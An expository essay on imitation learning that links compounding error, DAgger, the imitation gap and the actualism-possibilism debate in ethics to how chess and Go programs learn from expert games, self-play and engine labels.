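A program moves one square at a time across a grid. The start and the goal are at opposite ends of the bottom row, and the squares between them are a cliff. The program loses 1 point for each step. If it steps into the cliff, it loses 100 points and goes back to the start. While it learns, the program takes the action it currently rates best nine times out of ten and otherwise picks one at random, because it can't discover that another action is better without trying it.

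After each step, both methods correct their estimate for the action just taken, $Q(S, A)$, towards the reward $R$ plus an estimate for the next square, $S'$:

$$\text{SARSA: } R + Q(S', A') \qquad\qquad \text{Q-learning: } R + \max_{a} Q(S', a)$$

SARSA uses $A'$, the action the program takes next, which is sometimes random. Q-learning uses the best-rated action on the next square, whether or not the program takes it.

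If one step in ten is random and can go in any of four directions, each step beside the cliff carries a 2.5 per cent risk of falling. In the usual layout the cliff is ten squares long, so a program that keeps to the edge falls on roughly one attempt in four. Q-learning still learns the path along the edge, which is the shortest and would be best if no steps were random. SARSA learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid and scores better during training. If the random steps are gradually reduced to zero, both methods end up with the edge path, just as the six-move sacrifice becomes the right choice for a program that has improved enough.

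Much like Q-learning, a program that learns from grandmasters' results values each move as if a better player would make the later ones. For this program, though, the better player is a real expert who sometimes makes mistakes.

### Professor Procrastinate

In *The Alignment Problem*, Christian connects imitation with a debate in ethics about whether people should take their own future failings into account when deciding what to do. Possibilists hold that you should do whatever is part of the best course of action open to you. Actualists hold that you should do what is best given what you will actually do later.

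Holly Smith published the standard case in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took it up in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986), an influential defence of actualism. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will ask someone else, get mediocre comments and get a second-rate job. If she agrees and never writes them, the student will get no job. She is able to write the comments, but if she agrees to, she won't.

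A possibilist concludes that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing she can do, while an actualist concludes that she ought to decline. PhilPapers' *actualism and possibilism in ethics* describes the general pattern as one in which doing something well is best, refraining is second best, and doing it badly is worst, but the person would do it badly. A queen sacrifice by a player who can't follow it up fits this pattern.

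The main objection to possibilism is that it can require a step that leads to the worst outcome. Even if the student will commit suicide without comments, possibilism still requires the professor to agree to write them, however certain it is that she won't. Possibilists reply that she has an unconditional duty to agree and write, and perhaps also a conditional duty to decline, given that she won't write. Critics respond that a friend who knows her habits should surely advise her to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, accepts that the friend should say this but denies that it makes the advice true. If a child always does the opposite of what it is told, and lives depend on its turning right, we should tell it to turn left, even though it ought to turn right.

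The chief complaint against actualism is that it excuses people too easily. The professor escapes a duty merely because she is disposed to neglect it. In a harsher example from the encyclopedia, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, though he could kill nobody on either day. According to actualism, he should kill the one. Actualists answer that ignoring what he would do leads to nine more deaths.

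Jackson and Pargetter's own position is less one-sided than the label suggests. The blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes them as holding that the professor ought to say no, and also that she ought to say yes and then write. She can't do both. They think this is harmless because her reason for saying no is that she wouldn't write, and that reason would disappear if she said yes and wrote. But they must give up a principle most people take for granted, that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. Timmerman and his co-author Cohen defend a different compromise, in which what a person practically ought to do depends partly on their shortcomings, and may be a wrong act now that prevents a worse one later.

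Much of this dispute is about blame, and a weak chess player is not to blame for missing a move. He has only one of the two kinds of ability that the philosophers distinguish. He can make each of the six exact moves, since each is legal when its turn comes, but wanting at the outset to play all six doesn't mean he will, because he doesn't know what they are. The professor won't write her comments either, but in the ordinary version she could sit down and write them. When the obstacle is ignorance, it is hard to see how the possibilist's advice helps a player who simply wants to win this game, and the actualist rule is the sensible one for choosing a move. A coach might still tell a pupil to sacrifice in a practice game, because the pupil won't learn to finish attacks if he avoids all the ones that are still too hard for him.

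### How small mistakes grow

A program that clones behaviour has the same problem, even though it doesn't estimate values. If it recognises positions where the sacrifice is sound, it will sacrifice in them about as often as experts do and then have to play on with its own skill. Its mistakes will also take it into situations that are missing from the records, where it has had no chance to learn what an expert would do.

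Driving is a clear example. In the early 1990s Dean Pomerleau, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a neural network to steer by copying him, and it drove for two hours from Pittsburgh to Lake Erie without his intervention. But as Christian explains in his conversation with Wiblin and Harris, an imitator that slightly misjudges a curve ends up at an odd angle to the road. A competent driver is never in that position, so the training data doesn't show how to recover from it. The imitator is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the situations in its training data. Researchers call this compounding error.

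Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad it can get. Let $T$ be the number of steps in a task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the clone's error rate, meaning the average probability per step that it chooses differently from the expert in the situations the expert meets. If $J(\pi)$ is the clone's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ the expert's, then

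$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to go wrong and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can spoil. In the worst case, the clone makes all its mistakes at the first step and never recovers. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 over a task of 100 steps, such a clone goes wrong at the start of 1 run in 100 and loses all 100 steps, an average loss of 1. Over 1,000 steps, it goes wrong at the start of 1 run in 10 and loses all 1,000, an average loss of 100. Making the task ten times as long therefore makes the loss a hundred times as large. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the average losses would be 0.01 and 0.1.

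### Letting the expert correct the learner

The natural remedy is to find out what the expert would do in the situations the learner gets into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The program first trains on a recording of the expert performing the task. Then the program performs the task, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action he or she would have taken. The program adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains again and makes another attempt. Christian describes the expert and the program as trading control of the car at random, with the expert driving less and less, but this is an optional variant. In the simplest version, after the first round the expert only supplies labels.

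Ross and colleagues tried the simplest version on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space, where the kart can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering. Five times a second, the program computed a steering angle from a weighted sum of the colour values in a picture shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled pictures. After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. A program trained only on the human's own laps did not improve as more were added, because those laps were nearly all alike and none showed a recovery.

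DAgger's guarantee replaces one factor of $T$ with a number $u$:

$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon$$

The error rate $\epsilon$ now refers to the situations that the learner itself meets. $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately, so it is a difference between two values under the expert's policy. A good driver can straighten a badly angled car within a second or two, so $u$ is small and the loss grows only in proportion to the length of the trip. If even the expert can't repair the damage, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the loss can again grow with $T^2$. In the six-move attack, one wrong move loses the game no matter who plays on. DAgger could still teach a program the six moves if an expert labelled its attempts, but the labels on positions after a miss would be worthless.

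DAgger also needs an expert who can answer questions. Nobody can ask the grandmasters of the past what they would have played in a position that a program reached by mistake. Sometimes the missing examples can be collected in an easier way. Wiblin describes fitting a car with extra cameras that face slightly left and right. The left-facing camera shows what the driver would see if the car had veered left, so the designers label its view "turn right". A Swiss group did the same with a hiker who wore three cameras on an Alpine trail, and used the pictures to teach a small drone to follow paths. This works only where someone can tell in advance what a mistake will look like and how to correct it.

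### What later theory changed

Foster and colleagues show that the case that cloning is inherently worse than methods like DAgger is weaker than it looked. Researchers had based that case on the $T^2$ bound for more than a decade. They study a common form of cloning in which the program assigns a probability to each possible action and is penalized by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's choice. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the program uses one set of parameters for every step, the reward lost grows only in proportion to the length of the task, even with rewards at every step. Without further assumptions, no method that involves querying the expert can do better in general.

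This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell's bound, which takes the error rate as given. Foster and colleagues ask how large the error will be after training on a certain number of complete episodes. Suppose the program chooses from a list of candidate policies that includes the expert's. A candidate that often goes wrong at the first step will soon disagree with one of the recorded episodes, and the program can discard it. The remaining candidates match the expert from beginning to end in nearly all episodes, so the worst case of many early mistakes becomes unlikely. If the program instead learns a separate policy for each step, a longer task gives it more to learn, and the total error can again grow with the square of the task's length.

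In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer episodes did not make the clone worse relative to the expert. They still expect cloning to be unstable in some practical settings where consulting the expert would help, and they think theorists' assumptions are too coarse to explain when this happens. Their own analysis assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidate policies. This matters a good deal for records of human decisions, because an expert who acts on something the program can't see follows a policy that no candidate can reproduce.

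A different assumption fails when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. A program can match an expert's chess move exactly, but its steering angle will nearly always be off by some fraction of a degree. If every deviation counts as an error, the program errs at every step, so $\epsilon$ is 1 and the $T^2$ bound is useless. The outcome depends on whether small deviations fade or grow. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that they can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where a disturbance would fade both with no one at the controls and with the expert in control.

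The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's way of steering is safe in his own system but makes the other one unstable, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. It would be safe in both if it did nothing, but then it wouldn't be imitating the expert. Any smooth, predictable policy that imitates the expert well will destabilise one of the two systems, and small errors there multiply at every step. In a simulation of such a system, plain cloning drifted badly. Doing nothing or steering at random gave larger errors at first but ended up better than every policy that had learned from the expert.

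Simchowitz and colleagues built that system to be hard, and the theorem is about the worst case. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments also has continuous actions, but its clone showed no such growth. Two methods reduced the drift in the simulation. In what robotics researchers call action chunking, the program carries out several actions before observing the situation again. A diffusion policy draws actions at random from a learned distribution whose shape changes with the situation. Even plain cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. But if the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

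In Simchowitz and colleagues' setting, the expert's action depends only on the recorded state. There are no private reasons or confounders, and the learner sees everything the expert sees. Its errors can still compound, because the recordings cover only the situations that the expert's own skill produces. They don't show what he would do in situations he never reaches. Writing down his reasons would help only if the learner could use them to work out how to act in those situations too.

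The kart experiment separates the two problems fairly well. The program received only a tiny version of the picture the human driver saw, yet DAgger ended the falls without adding any detail to it. The program already had enough information to stay on the track but lacked examples of a kart in trouble.

Ross and colleagues' other game, Super Mario Bros., is a less clear-cut case. The expert was a planning program that used the game's internal state to simulate the consequences of each action, while the learner had only features of the image. Plain cloning often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, since the expert always jumped well before reaching one. DAgger taught the learner to get unstuck, and in its best version Mario covered an average of about 3,030 units of a stage about 4,250 units long. The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining shortfall came from information only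 the planner had.

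## What changed when chess programs could test moves

DAgger needs an expert to label the situations a learner gets into. A chess program can get the same information more easily because it can apply the rules of the game. It can make a move that no grandmaster would make, then play on to test the result. Since about 2015, programmers have used this ability in several ways to supply the evidence that expert games lack.

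### Random moves in Giraffe

*Giraffe* (Lai, 2015), a master's thesis at Imperial College London, describes a chess program that scores positions with a neural network. Lai wanted the training positions to resemble those in real games but also to include ones where one side is far ahead. Such positions seldom occur in real games, but a search that considers every legal move constantly reaches them, and the network has to score them.

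Lai took 5 million positions from a database of games between computers and made one random legal move in each. He puts the total at about 175 million positions, presumably because a chess position has about 35 legal moves on average. In each round of training, Giraffe played itself for 12 moves from each of 256 of these positions. Lai then corrected the program's score for each starting position according to how its scores changed over those moves, giving early changes more weight than late ones. He did not use the results of the original games.

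The random move serves the same purpose as the coin toss that decided whether players sacrificed. Because it is chosen without an expert's reasons for giving up the queen, nothing unrecorded links the choice to the outcome. If 3 of the 35 legal moves leave the queen where the opponent can take it, about one in twelve training positions starts with that blunder. The random moves also add some of the examples that expert games lack, though only within one move of positions that occurred in games. Because Giraffe plays the moves that follow, its scores reflect its own skill rather than an expert's.

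Earlier programmers had also noticed the shortage of unequal positions. According to Lai, the programmers of Falcon took one position from each of 10,000 grandmaster games and changed every position so that it was White's turn. If Black was about to recapture a piece, giving White the turn takes away that chance, so the change produces more positions with unequal material.

Giraffe's score on a 1,500-position test of strategic understanding rose from about 6,000 to about 9,500 out of 15,000 during training. Lai estimated that it played at roughly the level of an International Master, the title below grandmaster. He reports no version trained without the random moves, so it is unclear how much they contributed to these results.

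### AlphaGo's value network

AlphaGo's developers first tried to train its value network on human games, then stopped using those games for it. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports the errors for both attempts. The network predicts a game's result, scored as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the real result. A network that output 0 for every position would have an error of 1.

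| Games used for training | Error on training positions | Error on new positions |
|---|---|---|
| Human games from an online Go server | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Self-play games | 0.226 | 0.234 |

Silver and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, so it isn't a measured case of the queen story. Successive positions in a game of Go differ by one stone and share the same final result. Training on whole games therefore gave the network many nearly identical positions with the same answer, and it memorised how particular games ended. Their self-play set contained 30 million positions, each from a different game, which made memorisation much harder.

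A hidden reason would have affected the figures differently. A chess program that has wrongly learned that queen sacrifices win would have about the same prediction error on new grandmaster games as on old ones, because grandmasters choose their sacrifices just as carefully in both. It would go wrong only when it began choosing moves itself. So AlphaGo's figures are no evidence that its human games misled it in this way, but they don't rule it out.

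Silver and colleagues also changed the number of positions per game and the players at the same time. Taking one position from each human game would have separated the two effects, but it would have left them with only about 200,000 positions, because their roughly 30 million human positions came from games of about 150 moves each. The two errors on new positions were also measured on different sets of games, so some of the improvement may be only because self-play games are easier to predict.

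AlphaGo still used human games to train the network that suggested moves for its search to consider. This network predicted the expert's move 57 per cent of the time. A version improved by self-play beat it in more than 80 per cent of games, but the search worked better with the human-trained version. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because people choose a variety of promising moves, while self-play training settles on a single best one. The self-play version was better for training AlphaGo to judge positions.

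### AlphaZero and Leela

AlphaZero (2017), from the same company, used no human games. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method works in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. Training begins with a network with random weights. The program plays against itself, picking every move with a search that uses the network. The network then learns to predict which moves the search chose and who won. The next round uses the improved network, which makes the search stronger and gives the network better games to learn from.

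In its early games, a chess program that can test moves gives away its queen in many kinds of positions and learns how those games end. It still learns partly by imitation, but the expert it copies is its own search, which uses only information available to the network.

Self-play alone had failed for NeuroChess, which differed from AlphaZero in scale and search. Thrun's longest series had 2,400 games, while the version of AlphaZero tested in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) had learned from 44 million, about 18,000 times as many. In AlphaZero's kind of training, the search typically runs the network hundreds of times for each position. NeuroChess looked only two half-moves ahead, plus exchanges.

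### Labels from an engine

Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million human games from Lichess, a free chess server, but ignored their results. Instead, they had Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, score each position and every legal move in it. Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second on each move and produced about 15 billion scored moves. These included queen sacrifices that no player in the data would have considered.

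They then compared three ways to learn from Stockfish. An action-value network predicts the score of each move in a position and plays the one with the highest predicted score. A state-value network predicts the score of a position, and chooses a move by scoring every position it could move to. A behavioural-cloning network predicts Stockfish's best move and plays it. None of them used search. The ratings below come from tournaments between the three networks, with the cloning network set at zero. A player with a 250-point lead is expected to score about 81 per cent of the available points.

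| What the network predicts | Same number of games | Same number of training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | +492 | +252 |
| Value of each position | +257 | +264 |
| Stockfish's best move | 0 | 0 |

With the same number of games, the action-value network gets about 29 times as many examples, because each legal move in a position is a separate example. When Ruoss and colleagues gave each network 40 million examples, the action-value network lost its lead over the state-value network but still beat the cloning network. A label on a poor move therefore seems to be about as useful as a label on one more position. They suspect that the name of the best move carries less information than a score, and that training on Stockfish's preferences across all legal moves would close most of the gap with cloning.

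The result shows that human games can be a good source of positions when the scores come from something other than the players' results. It doesn't show that copying people is worse than judging outcomes, because the cloning network copied an engine. It also doesn't test the error in the queen story, because no network learned from who won the human games.

Networks trained on scores for every move still made bad sacrifices. Ruoss and colleagues trained their largest network on all 10 million games and asked strong players to review how it played. The reviewers found that it frequently gave up material for long-term advantage, sometimes correctly. In one game it gave up a knight to expose the enemy king. Stockfish evaluated the sacrifice as unsound, but the human opponent missed the narrow path to an advantage and blundered six moves later. The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games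 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. The reviewers thought that its optimistic style worked less well against engines, which are good at finding refutations. Ruoss and colleagues also mention that people tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on, and that ratings from the two groups may not be comparable.

Some of the optimism may come from the labels. A Stockfish score estimates how well a position will turn out for a player who continues like Stockfish, but this network had to play on without search. It has the same problem as the learning program that starts an expert's six-move attack, although Ruoss and colleagues don't draw this conclusion.

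### How a search checks a sacrifice

The basic search in chess, minimax, assumes that both players choose the best move they can see. If $V_0$ is the program's evaluation function and $s_a$ is the position after move $a$, then the score from looking $d$ half-moves ahead is

$$V_d(s) = \max_a \left[-V_{d-1}(s_a)\right]$$

The minus sign is there because a good position for the opponent is bad for the player. Lai gives the example of a queen that captures a pawn on the last move of the search. The program counts the pawn as won because the search ends before a second pawn, which protects the first, can take the queen. Searching one half-move further corrects this case but creates the same problem at the new limit. Programs therefore keep searching captures until the position is quiet, and only then apply the evaluation function.

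A search like this catches the blunder in Kasparov's story almost immediately, which is why NeuroChess was fairly safe from it. Confirming a sound sacrifice takes much longer. If the player needs six exact moves afterwards, the program must search thirteen half-moves, counting the sacrifice, to find the win. A program that searches less deeply will usually keep its queen. If it does search deeply enough to find the win, it has also found the six moves it needs to finish the attack.

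AlphaGo and its successors search more selectively. At each step, AlphaGo's search follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached after trying move $a$, $P$ is the probability that the policy network gives the move, and $N$ is how often the search has tried it. If the policy network has learned to give bad sacrifices high probability, the search will try them first. The opponent's replies then lower $Q$, the bonus $u$ shrinks with each try, and the search switches to other moves. The search is worse at correcting the opposite mistake, because it may never try a sound sacrifice to which the policy network gives almost no probability.

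The ratings that Ruoss and colleagues measured show how much search adds to networks trained by self-play. The first two columns list ratings for the policy network alone and the value network alone, and the third lists the rating with a search of 400 tries per move.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

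NeuroChess also used search, and it still brought its queen out too early. Thrun doesn't discuss why the search failed to prevent this, but the likely reason is that the mistake loses time instead of material. The search applied the learned evaluation at the end of each line, and that evaluation rated a central queen as good. In the printed game, Black's knight drove the queen from d5 to d4, which is also a central square. A search a few half-moves deep would have reached a position where Black had developed another piece, but the evaluation would still have rewarded White's queen for being in the centre. Any loss of material would have come much later, if at all. A search can correct a learned value only if the consequences fall within its depth or the evaluation at the end of the line doesn't contain the same error.

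Evaluating and searching are less separate than this suggests. Monroe and colleagues cite a study by Erik Jenner and others, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), which found signs of planning inside one of Leela's networks. Such a network may partly work through the follow-up to a sacrifice before it scores the position, even without a separate search. Ruoss and colleagues' tests of network depth fit this idea. Among networks of the same total size, those with 2 or 4 layers solved between 40 and 55 per cent of chess puzzles, while those with 8 to 32 layers solved about 80 per cent. More layers allow more steps of calculation, though they could help in other ways.

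By 2026, self-play and search remained strong at the top level. Monroe and colleagues gave Leela a new network design that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input, which raised its rating by more than 100 points over the older design. Versions with the new design beat Stockfish in several online computer tournaments. Stockfish's own network, at least in version 16, learned from the scores of an earlier Stockfish that relied on human chess heuristics. Its human knowledge of how to score a position came from rules programmers had written, not from the results of grandmaster games.

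Leela's new network learned from a fixed collection of self-play games in which an earlier Leela had searched before each move. Its policy part is therefore a clone, and without search it was rated 2,374, compared with 2,299 for Ruoss and colleagues' best network on the same scale. Its training data recorded how the search had divided its tries among all the moves, not just which move it played. This fits Ruoss and colleagues' suspicion about why their cloning network did badly, but the two projects differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

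### Programs that copy people on purpose

Unlike all these programs, Maia, which Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in 2020, is meant to predict the move that a person of a given rating would make, including mistakes. If players rated 1,100 often leave the queen undefended in some kind of position, a good version of Maia does too. Losing the queen, which was a failure in Kasparov's program, can therefore be a correct prediction in Maia. Such models are useful as practice opponents and for coaches who want to know which mistakes a pupil is likely to make.

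Monroe and colleagues (2026) trained the latest version, Maia-3, on fast games played on Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025, and gave it both players' ratings. On 884,049 positions from other games, it predicted 57.1 per cent of the moves people made, compared with 51.6 per cent for the original Maia and 52.0 for Maia-2. Allie, the previous best, reached 55.7 per cent without search and 55.9 with it. Search hardly helps a program predict people's moves, though it adds hundreds of rating points to a program built to win. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) uses separate statistics of move sequences for seven levels of skill, which takes much less computation, and improves on its own benchmark by up to 39.1 per cent.

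No model will predict people's moves with close to 100 per cent accuracy, since people choose different moves in the same position. Some of this variation comes from things the current position doesn't show, such as a player's plans or a shortage of time. Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3 predicted moves substantially better when they also gave it the seven previous positions, though going back 31 positions brought no significant further gain. The rules of chess make most of this history irrelevant to the best move, but they point out that it can help predict a person's move, because people form plans and reveal their weaknesses as they play. They also removed positions in which a player was short of time, because moves in those are noisier.

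### Models that outplay their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Transcendence* that a network trained to copy human chess players can sometimes play better than they do. They trained language-model-style networks on the written moves of Lichess games, without showing them a board or telling them the rules. They used separate networks for players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500. The first two reached ratings of roughly 1,450 to 1,500, well above anyone in their training data. The third did not play better than the players it copied.

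The effect depends on how the network chooses among the moves it considers likely. Suppose that $k$ players are equally represented in the data and that $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that player $i$ makes move $y$ in position $x$. A network that fits the data perfectly learns their average:

$$\bar{f}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

If the network picks moves at random in the proportions it learned from the players, its expected reward is the average of their rewards, which can't exceed the best player's. To do better, the network has to favour the most probable moves. Programmers control this with a setting called temperature. At 1, the network uses the learned proportions. Near 0, it nearly always plays the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players.

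Lowering the network's temperature helps only where the players' errors are scattered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each player finds the best move in some position 40 per cent of the time and plays each of six bad moves 10 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 1, the network also plays the best move 40 per cent of the time. Near 0, it plays the best move every time. But if 60 per cent of the players choose the same tempting but bad capture, the network near 0 plays that capture every time and does worse than the players did.

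Zhang and colleagues found that the gain came mostly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to near 0 raised the network's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The network also matched Stockfish's first choice in 29.6 per cent of cases, up from 22.6. One would expect this if weak players make reasonable moves most of the time and lose through occasional blunders that differ from player to player.

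Zhang and colleagues attribute the third network's failure to a lack of variety in the data. A player rated 1,000 may resemble a player rated 1,500 who makes random slips, but a player rated 1,500 doesn't resemble a stronger player in the same way. The moves in their data did become less varied as the rating limit rose. However, they could measure this only in positions that occur more than a hundred times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game, and three networks are a small basis for a general rule. They also say that the effect removes errors and gives no evidence of solutions that a human expert couldn't find.

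*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on facts about fictional people and places. It simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. A language model trained on what they wrote answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. Abreu and colleagues add that real non-experts often share misconceptions, which a majority vote will then confirm. A model can still surpass each of its sources if people write mostly about what they know, because the best-informed answers then dominate each subject.

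That last condition is a kind of selection, and it helps the learner because the model can identify which subject a question belongs to. Grandmasters also selected their moments to sacrifice, but this misled the crude chess program, which couldn't identify the positions that made a sacrifice sound.

Voting doesn't reveal a reason that the experts share but the records omit. In the earlier example of 10,000 positions, experts sacrificed the queen in 190, and a crude program couldn't tell those from the rest. A clone that sampled moves in the experts' proportions would sacrifice in 1.9 per cent of positions, chosen at random, and win 49.6 per cent of its games. A clone that always played the most common move would never sacrifice and would win 50.4 per cent. It would avoid the bad sacrifices but also miss the good ones, while a program that recognises soundness could win 50.9 per cent.

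### Playing without a queen

Leela's developers have also built networks for games in which Leela starts without some of its pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the play of ordinary networks worsened quickly as more pieces were removed. Without a bishop, a network seemed to play as if it still had one, neglecting the weaknesses the missing bishop caused. Self-play from the normal starting position had presumably produced very few boards with a full set of pawns and no queen, so these networks' training data had a gap much like the one in expert games.

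Another difficulty is that most engines choose moves as if the opponent will play as well as they do. Lai defends this approach, arguing that it is risky to count on mistakes. But an engine that starts a queen down against such an opponent will lose whatever it plays, so it rates all its moves as about equally hopeless and has little basis for choosing between them. Leela's developers first used a setting called Contempt, which makes Leela treat its opponent as weaker than itself, and then trained networks specifically for handicap games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes the first of these networks, which learned from games in which Leela, a knight down, played an engine that imitated strong human players. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a forum post by someone involved in the project, networks trained for specific handicaps were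 much stronger than ordinary Leela with Contempt.

At the end of 2024, the queen-odds version of Leela performed at a rating between 2,000 and 2,700 on Lichess, depending on how much time the players had. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares its odd style to rock-paper-scissors. Choosing each option a third of the time makes a player impossible to exploit, but a player who knows the opponent's habits can win more often by choosing differently. In a related challenge, where Leela gives up its queen in return for a knight, it often steers towards blocked positions where a person can't see how to make progress. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026) reports that people who beat it needed more than 70 moves on average.

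So a position without a queen can be quite valuable to a program that has learned what its opponents do next. The value depends on the kind of opponent, as it did for Tal's unsound sacrifices, and on how much time the players have. In the queen-for-knight games, even one extra second per move helped the human players a great deal.

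## When a learner can copy an expert who sees more

A chess program can see the whole position and try any move, so it can work out a reason that a grandmaster never wrote down. Many learners can do neither. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and an expert knows which. The records of 1,000 rounds list the door he opened each time but not how he knew. He opened each door about 500 times and always found the prize, and nothing recorded beforehand distinguishes the left-door rounds from the right-door rounds. A learner that clones his behaviour will open each door half the time and find the prize half the time. A million more rounds wouldn't help, because the learner already matches how often he opened each door. Learning from the recorded results wouldn't help either, because the expert found the prize every time, whichever door he opened, so both doors look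 certain to win.

Now suppose the prize is a ticking clock, and the learner may listen at a door before opening one. Listening would let it win every round. But the expert never listens, because he already knows where the clock is, so a learner that copies him never listens either. DAgger, in which the expert labels each situation the learner gets into with the action he would take, doesn't fix this, because at the start of a round his label is always one of the two doors and never "listen". If the learner listened by accident, the labels that followed would agree with the ticking, so it could learn to use the sound once it had heard it, but it still wouldn't learn to listen for it.

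### The imitation gap

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, study students whose teacher has information that they lack. They use the name "imitation gap" for the difference between the teacher's policy and the one a student learns by imitating it. If $S$ is the full situation and $f(S)$ is the part the student observes, then a student that imitates as well as possible learns

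$$\pi^{\text{IL}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi^{\text{teach}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\right]$$

For each observation $o$, the student takes each action as often as the teacher does on average across the situations that look like $o$. With the two doors, the teacher always goes left in one situation and always goes right in the other, so the student picks each door half the time.

A coin toss can be much worse than what the student could do alone. In one of their examples, the student starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end, and the teacher knows which end. Suppose the corridor has ten squares on each side and the student sees only one square ahead. A sensible student would walk to one end and turn round if the goal wasn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. A student that imitates the teacher steps left or right at random until it sees an end, which takes about 91 steps on average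 to reach the goal.

Weihs and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version and varied how far the teacher and the student could see. Students came close to the best possible result when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did. They did much worse when the teacher saw even slightly further, although the widest gaps did not always give the worst results. A less well-informed teacher may therefore be a better choice.

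Their "Poisoned Doors" task is harsher. The first door gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a long code that the student doesn't know. The others are unlocked. One, which changes from round to round, gives 2, and the rest give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and opens it. With four doors, a student that imitates the teacher picks one of the three unlocked doors at random and averages −0.67, when it could have learned the code and earned 1 every time. In the experiment, pure imitation scored −0.59. Pure reinforcement learning scored 0, which is what a program gets if it learns to avoid the unlocked doors but never finds the code. Combining the two in the usual ways still gave a negative score.

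Weihs and colleagues' own method, ADVISOR, scored 1. It trains a second, auxiliary policy purely by imitation and checks how closely this policy can reproduce the teacher's action in each situation. The main policy then learns from a weighted mixture of two errors:

$$w \cdot (\text{imitation error}) + (1 - w) \cdot (\text{reward-based error}), \qquad w = e^{-\alpha d}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the teacher's policy and the auxiliary policy, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight $w$ falls as $d$ grows. The student imitates the teacher where it can, since $w$ is near 1 there, and learns from rewards where the teacher is using something the student doesn't see. Trial and error alone would almost never find a long code, so the teacher presumably supplied the digits once the student had chosen the locked door on its own.

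ADVISOR also helped in tasks that nobody had designed around the gap. In simulated houses, it reached a given point in 88 per cent of attempts, compared with 79 per cent for reinforcement learning and 77 for imitation. But when the task was to find a certain kind of object, reinforcement learning ended slightly ahead, at 32 per cent to 30. The method needs an environment to practise in and a reward that measures how well each attempt went. With both, a learner at the two doors could discover that listening helps, but someone who has only the expert's records can't use the method.

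### When an expert is imitable

A learner can sometimes do as well as an expert without knowing everything the expert knew. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020) found the exact conditions under which this is possible for a single decision. They assume that the records don't include the reward, as is common in imitation learning, so the learner can't estimate how good any policy is. It can only try to match the expert's performance, which it assumes is good.

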